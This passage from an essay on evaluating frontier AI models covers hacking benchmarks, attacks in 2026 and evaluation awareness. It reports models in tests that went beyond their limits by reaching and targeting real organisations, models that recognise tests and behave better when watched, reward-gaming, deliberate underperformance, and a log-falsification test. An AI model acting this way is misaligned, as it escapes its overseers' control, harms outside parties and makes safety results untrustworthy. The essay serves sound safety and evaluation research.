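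On Irregular's test of unreported flaws in real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so the test can still register progress. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model, though the difference may be chance if the categories are small.

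### Zero Energy

No model had completed any of the simulated networks until April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate network, The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two tests. An evaluation of an early version can therefore be out of date before the final version becomes public.

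AISI responded with harder networks. It worked with the American security company SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that nobody planted a route through it. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the research area.

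Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for some time. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

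*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded in every run, so only time and cost now distinguish them on this network. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the network may still sometimes stop the model, though an attacker who fails can usually try again for about another $168.

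AISI published a long list of reasons for caution:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
- A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

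Most of these made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. The lack of a security team probably matters most, since an attack that takes 15 to 43 hours gives people time to notice it. The setup error gave the models a start that AISI had not intended, so the result provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. On the other hand, AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

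Even with those reservations, the older model's failures show that Zero Energy was a demanding test. The two newer models devised new techniques and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

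Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The definition covers only what the model can do, not who would use it or what they would gain.

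### The case against capability scores

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who worked at the network company Cisco, objected to this in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They started from ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and partly shows how often it will happen, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but the rest depends on the attackers.

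Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected attackers to adopt AI if it cut their costs, let them attack more victims at once, required less skill or helped them avoid detection. They expected the damage to depend on who adopted it, whether it made new kinds of attack possible and whether it let more people become attackers.

Their main example was phishing, which means using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Researchers had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails, and the models seemed to meet most of the conditions for adoption. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's phishing count dropped suddenly when a provider of free web addresses closed, which suggests that a shortage of web addresses had limited phishers more than a shortage of well-written emails.

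The tests may have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a model that writes flawless emails is no use to them.

They also pointed to a decade of research on images altered slightly to fool AI systems. One founding paper had more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of a criminal using its technique to cause harm in a working system, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore masks instead.

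Part of this evidence is weak. The phishing figures count reported attacks, so they would miss an improvement that made each email more successful without increasing the number sent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allowed that attackers might be slow to adopt the technology. In their own test, they put 100 realistic technical questions to models, found that the models usually cooperated but were only moderately accurate, and rated the risk from this use as moderate. The test had a large gap, because none of the questions was about breaking into a network or moving between machines inside one, which the simulated networks do test.

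### What attackers did in 2026

For most of 2026, the evidence fitted the critique. Models were finding flaws rapidly, and software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that there was still no comparable rise in attacks on 22 September. In early November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the number of flaws criminals exploited.

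Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that AI agents running on software written for security testing had attacked organisations in several sectors. The size of the increase is uncertain because the NCSC gave no figures and investigators who look for AI will find more of it.

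The NCSC said AI gave attackers more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, largely the reasons for adoption that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had listed. It also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

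If that is right, The Last Ones is a more relevant test than Zero Energy, though the Zero Energy result is more impressive. The criminals in the NCSC's account used known weaknesses against organisations that had neglected basic security. The Last Ones, a small and badly defended network, looks more like those victims' networks, whereas Zero Energy tests whether a model can invent a way into a well-protected one. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones seven months before the NCSC's warning.

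The delay may arise because attackers, according to the NCSC, mostly use cheap models with public weights or buy illegal access to commercial ones. In August, The Decoder reported AISI's estimate that open models were about four months behind the leading ones on small cyber tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI considers the second figure weaker because it comes from few networks, and AISI can't tell whether a model failed because of poor hacking or poor long-term planning. But if these estimates are right, a frontier model's score gives some warning of what criminals will be able to run within a year, with any built-in refusals removed. This forecast is a better argument for capability tests than the one Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticized, which treated scores as a measure of present risk.

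Better-funded attackers adopted AI too. The consultancy Booz Allen, which urges the United States to speed up its own AI cyber work, mentions two examples in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, AI did almost all the work. In August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI to attack several government organisations in an Asian country.

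So the claim that attackers barely use these abilities is out of date. The complaint about method still holds, because none of the scores showed when attackers would start, which ones would, or what they would gain. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's proposal to include economic measures is now easy to follow, since AISI publishes costs. An attack makes financial sense when

*p × V > c,*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker gains from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. At $168 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, an attack pays if a success is worth more than $16,800. That leaves out the cost of getting access, selling what was stolen and avoiding arrest, and an evaluation could try to estimate those as well. The sum also shows why a fall in cost can matter without any new ability: attacks on small companies, which were never worth a skilled person's time, become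 profitable.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of the company's own AI tool.

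Ori Segal, a security executive, argued that this was the only new part of the theft and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He thought the important change was that the victim had AI, whether or not the thieves did.

The theft had little in common with the tests. AISI chose the target in Zero Energy, while the thieves chose a company that held billions in a form they could move quickly. The models AISI tested started with a connection to the network and finished within two days, typically for a few hundred dollars, whereas the thieves spent months on preparation. Zero Energy has no staff to deceive with sham interviews. The goal there was to obtain an administrator's password data, but the thieves still had to get the money out.

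The biggest difference is the role of the AI. Every test described so far gives the attacker a model and measures how far it gets. If Segal is right, evaluators would have learned almost nothing about this theft from even a perfect measurement of the attackers' model. A more useful test would have had a red team measure how easily an outsider could take control of Binance's tool, and what the tool could then reach. Such a test covers the safeguards on a particular installation, with that company's permissions and data, so the company that installs the tool has to run it. An AI developer can't run it once for everybody before release.

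Segal's argument has limits. An investigation can show that somebody hijacked a tool, but attackers who used a chatbot to write the job advertisements or study the company might leave no sign of it. They may also have used AI even if they could have managed without it. A single theft by a probably well-funded group is weak evidence about ordinary criminals, whom the NCSC worries about most. It does suggest that the largest losses can come from attackers who already have skill and patience, for whom a capable model adds relatively little.

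### The cost of realism

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by giving a model what an attacker would have, including internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

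AISI had its own incident in the same month. To see what models could do for a capable attacker, it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

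Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other nine runs were among Mythos 5's 43 (21%). Some agents used what others had left online, so the runs were not independent and these percentages are not reliable rates of misbehaviour. AISI had also worded the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

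AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. It was relying on general security monitoring that was not designed to follow an evaluation in progress. AISI had also not told the agents to keep their internet use within the test, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need telling. It admitted that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

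AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor each run while it is under way, and review how it designs tests, including checking that every task has a legitimate solution. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work. The pause lasted about two months. At the time, AISI's figures suggested that models' abilities were doubling in less than five months.

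Irregular had a similar problem, but the cause was a configuration error. It had meant to keep its test offline and had told the models that they had no internet access, but the error gave it to them. After both incidents, OpenAI (2026) said that it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including the scope of tests, internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. In both incidents, as in Zero Energy, the test was not set up as its designers believed, though the Zero Energy error affected only the score.

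OpenAI changed its own practice in stages. It stopped some training for two weeks in August and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved frontier training and evaluation to offline environments. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

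Testing models offline protects people outside the test, but makes the results less applicable to real-world conditions. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", and that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that others share this view.

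Evaluators can get some realism without involving strangers. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers spent two weeks using models to look for security mistakes in AISI's own cloud systems. The systems were real and their owner had agreed to the test, although one organisation's cloud is a small sample. After the July incident, AISI recreated the unsanctioned behaviour in simulations and found it more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. Simulations are safe, but they show how a model behaves in real systems only if the model treats the two alike. AISI is not sure that the agents in July knew they were dealing with real people.

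It is also unclear which tests the law covers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The article says some lawyers replied that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

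The lawyers have a reasonable case on the wording. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the article does not make clear whether a simulated test becomes a real-world one if the model gets out by accident. The exclusion would also be harder to apply to tests of a model already on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not apply to tests of unreleased models with their safeguards off, which are among the most dangerous tests developers run. Article 2(8) still requires such work to comply with other EU law.

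## Tests that models recognise as tests

The agents in AISI's July incident may have mistaken real people for part of the test. In most safety tests the people are invented, and the problem is instead that a model may work this out. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Awareness usually distorts tests of ability less, because a model that recognises an exam question still has to answer it. But Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and obtained the test's answers. A model could also deliberately score below its ability.

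A good result on a test of behaviour proves much less than one on a test of ability. Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it could do something harmful, and any capable model can act harmlessly when the situation looks like a test. Similarly, a driving test shows whether a candidate can park, but reveals little about whether they speed when alone.

### Measuring awareness

Evaluators can ask a model to distinguish test transcripts from real ones, count its remarks about testing, or change the cues that suggest a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

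In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test. The material came from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks and real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. Models also did far better than chance at identifying what a test was for. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* adds that most of the models were overconfident, and that the researchers wanted future test protocols to measure awareness of being tested separately.

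OpenAI later applied several measures to one model, GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify its transcripts by whether they came from a test. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, for statements that it was in a test of its alignment. A broader search covered "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario.

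| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming the score of a task | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

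A classifier that catches nearly every test and wrongly flags 5.38% of real use would score about 0.97 on Needham and colleagues' scale, above their human baseline, although its transcripts differed from theirs and may have been easier. The classifier relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

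The first column shows how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about this during the task, and the classifier had the advantage of reading the whole transcript. The other columns are closer to what the model was considering at the time, but their results depend heavily on the definition used. In the tests for gaming a score, the broader search found related reasoning in three-quarters of the runs, but only 1.2% explicitly mentioned an alignment test. An evaluator who counted only explicit mentions might think the test was almost free of the problem.

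Even a broad search can miss remarks a model makes about being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which OpenAI wrote with Apollo Research, reports that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms, so a simple keyword count would be a poor measure of how often such remarks occur.

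During a stage of training meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained o3 on alignment tests at that stage, which suggests that a developer can make a model more aware of tests without trying to.

Chinese models show a similar trend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models. The figures come from Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, gives a score of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. We would need to know that the method was the same before comparing this score with those in the table, since GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 27% to 100% on a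 single set of tests.

*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness and external validity as issues for fixed sets of tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said its newer models are getting better at spotting tests and tailoring their answers to them. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditors search for bad behaviour.

### What 1,000 clean runs are worth

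Suppose an evaluator runs a behaviour test 1,000 times and the model never does anything harmful. By the same 3/*n* rule as for GPT-4o's voice classifier, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful acts is below about 0.3%. If the rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 runs with no harmful act would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Suppose the model recognised 800 of the 1,000 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason. Those runs would have been clean regardless, so they contain no information about how the model behaves in real use. Only the other 200 runs count, so the limit rises from 0.3% to 3/200, or 1.5%. The evaluator would need 5,000 runs, with the same share recognised, to get back to 0.3%.

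The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent, and the grader catches every harmful act.
- The evaluator knows which 800 runs the model recognised.
- Recognition guarantees good behaviour in those runs.
- The 200 unrecognised runs are typical of the situations the model will meet in use, where it will not think it is in a test.

The last assumption is often doubtful. Scenarios with an obvious temptation are probably easier to recognise as tests, so the 200 left to the evaluator would be the milder ones. The 1.5% limit would then apply only to mild situations, and the model's behaviour under strong temptation would remain almost untested.

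Knowing which runs to discard is just as difficult. If the 1,000 clean runs had GPT-5.2's rates of awareness on the tests for scheming, discarding those in which the reasoning mentioned an alignment test would leave 732 runs and a limit of 0.41%. Discarding those with any metagaming would leave 381 runs and a limit of 0.79%. Discarding every run that GPT-5.2 could identify as a test when asked would leave no runs, so no limit could be calculated. That last approach is too pessimistic if the model often doesn't consider whether it is being tested until someone asks, but a reassuring result can still depend heavily on how awareness is measured.

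### Whether noticing a test changes behaviour

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves well because it noticed the test. Some of the best evidence against this comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied long tasks where an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use. If awareness simply made models careful, they should have behaved better in the tests.

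Hsu and Arnesen then told the agent that it was in an evaluation, and its performance did not change significantly. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and the correct purpose moved performance in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning it would have heeded in real use.

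o3's results don't show a simple effect either. In several tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the rate of bad actions stayed high or rose while the model reasoned a great deal about grading. In one test, which checked whether the model would deliberately do badly on questions to avoid unwelcome consequences, metagaming rose from 23.5% of runs after the ability training to 54.5% in the released model. Bad actions rose too, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

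There is also good evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer. Earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo found that o3's remarks about alignment tests affected how often it misbehaved. According to Bharadwaj's summary, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by AISI and the research company Goodfire, found that newer open-weight models mention testing more often and that this makes their measured safety too high.

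In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut and added one sentence to some of the prompts, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and the author calls the findings very tentative. But the fall from 34% to 7% is large, and a test that worked reasonably well on Fable 5.1 might give a misleading result on Fable 5.2.

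These results are more consistent than they first appear. The sentence in the Claude experiment mentioned a test and added that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose was what mattered. If this explanation is right, a model that correctly identifies the purpose will tend to look safer than it is, while one that misidentifies it may look more dangerous than it is. The explanation still needs a direct check, for instance by giving Fable 5.2 only the part of the sentence that mentions a test.

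An evaluator can put the size of the effect into the calculation. Let *n* be the number of runs, *r* the share that the model recognises and *k* its rate of harmful acts in recognised runs divided by its rate in unrecognised ones. After *n* clean runs, the limit on the rate in unrecognised situations is roughly

*3 / [n × (1 − r + r × k)].*

The limit for the example is 1.5% if recognition guarantees good behaviour (*k* = 0) and 0.3% if it makes no difference (*k* = 1). If we take only the ratios from the Claude experiment, *k* would be about 0.21 for Fable 5.2 and 0.93 for Fable 5.1, which gives limits of 0.82% and 0.32%. In Hsu and Arnesen's tests *k* would be above 1, so the simple limit of 0.3% would be slightly too cautious. To correct a result, an evaluator therefore needs to count remarks about testing and also estimate *k* for the particular model and, ideally, the particular test.

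### More realistic tools and data

The most direct remedy is to remove the signs of a test. AISI did some of this by building more realistic networks for its hacking tests. For agents, much of the difficulty is in simulating the tools. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and a reply that contradicts an earlier one can reveal that the setting is artificial. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would solve this, but the model could then do the damage the test is meant to predict.

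Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent, and had a newer model continue them. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only versions of network services. To check the realism, they gave a judging model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

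That is an impressive result, because comparing two continuations side by side should be easier than recognising one on its own. However, the researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and both used GPT-5.4. A stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original conversation also helps less when the new model departs from it, and new dangers may appear in those cases.

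Making tests more realistic can't eliminate every remark a model makes about being tested. In a LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant noted that models bring up testing when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this happens in real use too. A sensible target is therefore the rate of such remarks in real use, which is low but not zero.

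### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can also start from what users actually asked. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Look for new kinds of bad behaviour in the replies, and count the known kinds.
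5. Treat the counts as a forecast, and compare it with what happens after release.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of the simulated conversations, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Besides hiding the test, this method produces forecasts that can be checked against real behaviour. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the real rate of a bad behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI also had results from its usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as many as guessing would.

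Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the product their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that the method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

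A more basic limit of simulations is that they can miss rare failures. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the three-over-*n* rule, evaluators would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Handwritten tests with strong temptations remain necessary for such cases, although models recognise these tests most easily.

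Past conversations also can't cover uses that only a new model makes possible. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so its results are weak evidence of how a model handles uploaded photographs or recordings.

Outside testers also lack access to the best data, which are private. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to its release. The WildChat forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to an auditor with no other access, but too weak to support a release decision alone.

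Developers can also build tests from known failures. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Checking real use is the right approach, because a better score alone could mean only that the model had learned the test. However, developers can write such tests only after a failure has happened and somebody has noticed it.

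### Reading internal signals

A model may recognise a test without showing it in what it writes. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview from 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos showed test-aware behaviour without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for a pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, then suppress that pattern and rerun the behaviour test.

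*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes such an experiment. Suppressing one pattern made the model mention testing less and moderately increased its bad behaviour, to above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's ordinary test result therefore probably slightly overstated how well it behaves.

Suppressing any internal pattern might also disturb the model in ways unrelated to awareness. Anthropic checked for this by making random changes, which had much smaller effects. But suppressing its other candidate patterns for awareness also had much smaller effects, so a small effect could mean either that awareness hardly matters or that the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern. Outside testers can't repeat the experiment unless the developer lets them work with the model's internals.

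Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model to remove its awareness of tests, using its written reasoning or an internal detector as the signal, may only make the awareness harder to detect. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of its capability training and release, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't fully interpret these drops. The model may have started behaving well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI is using the remarks of this kind that models still make to check whether its new detection methods work, which will become harder if the remarks disappear.

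## Describing the attacker: threat profiles and risk models

Even if a model can't tell it is being tested, the test still has to represent someone's attempt to cause harm. Active Site's trial gave beginners a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. AISI's Zero Energy test gave models a network connection and no human guide. Each design implies a particular kind of attacker, and its results may be wrong for other kinds.

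### How developers describe attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project from Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. These policies set out what a company will do if a model reaches a given level of ability. This Zhang is not the Zhang who led the biology study.

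The company Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions of an attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors" without saying what resources it meant. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker for hacking or weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also found that major developers of models with public weights, such as DeepSeek, had mostly not described attackers, although they cannot withdraw a model after release.

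The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found similar gaps in its members' thresholds for hacking. Several thresholds depend on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and companies have to judge for themselves how much that is. The Forum adds that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and that companies generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

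Several companies say their tests should match what real attackers could do. Outsiders can't check this unless the company states what resources it assumes attackers have. For example, an evaluator must decide how many attempts to give the model. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, five attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 87%. An evaluator who stops at five is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the attacker has little time or money.

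### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Basic: writes prompts; Intermediate: runs a model independently; Advanced: builds tools around it; Expert: alters the model itself; Pioneer: makes technical breakthroughs | How much elicitation to do |
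| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed; Aware; Educated; Skilled; Authoritative | Whom to recruit, and which steps to do for them |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people; Group: up to 12; Specialised: up to 30; Structured: up to 100; Institutional: more than 100 | Whether people work in teams and divide the work |
| Operational infrastructure | General: public resources; Privileged: access through an institution, for example; Dedicated: own facilities; Extensive: large, permanent facilities | Which tools and equipment to supply |
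| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000; Low: up to $50,000; Moderate: up to $1 million; High: up to $10 million; Substantial: more | How much to spend on computing and services |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under a day; Expedient: up to a week; Deliberate: up to a month; Sustained: up to six months; Enduring: longer | How long the study lasts |

When elicitation is matched to skill, a test for a Basic attacker uses ordinary prompts, including attempts to talk the model out of a refusal. A test for an Expert should also include further training of the model and a systematic search for better prompts. Zhang wants evaluators to record this choice before they start. A reassuring result from ordinary prompting would then count as evidence about Basic attackers only.

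To account for the attacker's domain knowledge, Zhang suggests giving the model the results of any steps the attacker could already do. If the attacker is an engineer and the model gets an early engineering calculation wrong, a test of the whole task might end there, even though the real attacker would do the calculation and continue.

The tools provided in an evaluation should likewise match the attacker's resources. An evaluator who supplies a professional laboratory is not testing someone limited to public resources. Active Site's participants had little knowledge but used equipment of at least the Privileged tier, a combination that fits a new student or technician better than beginners in general.

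Money matters less than the tiers imply when the attack is mostly computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so an attacker with $1,000 could pay for five runs and one with $50,000 could pay for 297. Either attacker would first need a model that did not refuse.

The length of a study should reflect how long the attacker would persist, with extra time for participants to learn the set-up. If learning it takes three hours, a four-hour test leaves one hour for the task. Zhang based the time tiers partly on 272 terrorism cases with usable dates. A quarter of those plots took more than 285 days, far longer than any trial described so far. The number of hours worked also matters. Active Site's trial lasted long enough to fall in the Sustained tier, but its 39 sessions totalled at most 156 hours of laboratory work per person, which a determined attacker could do in a month.

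The tiers need testing before companies rely on them. In one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised researcher has hardly used AI beyond consumer products, which fits Basic, but Zhang rates this person Intermediate. In another, a criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang puts it in the tier for attackers who control their own. Zhang judged the taxonomy against a published checklist, which doesn't show whether two evaluators would put the same attacker in the same tiers.

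The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so somebody still has to choose which ones matter.

### One misuse, two attackers

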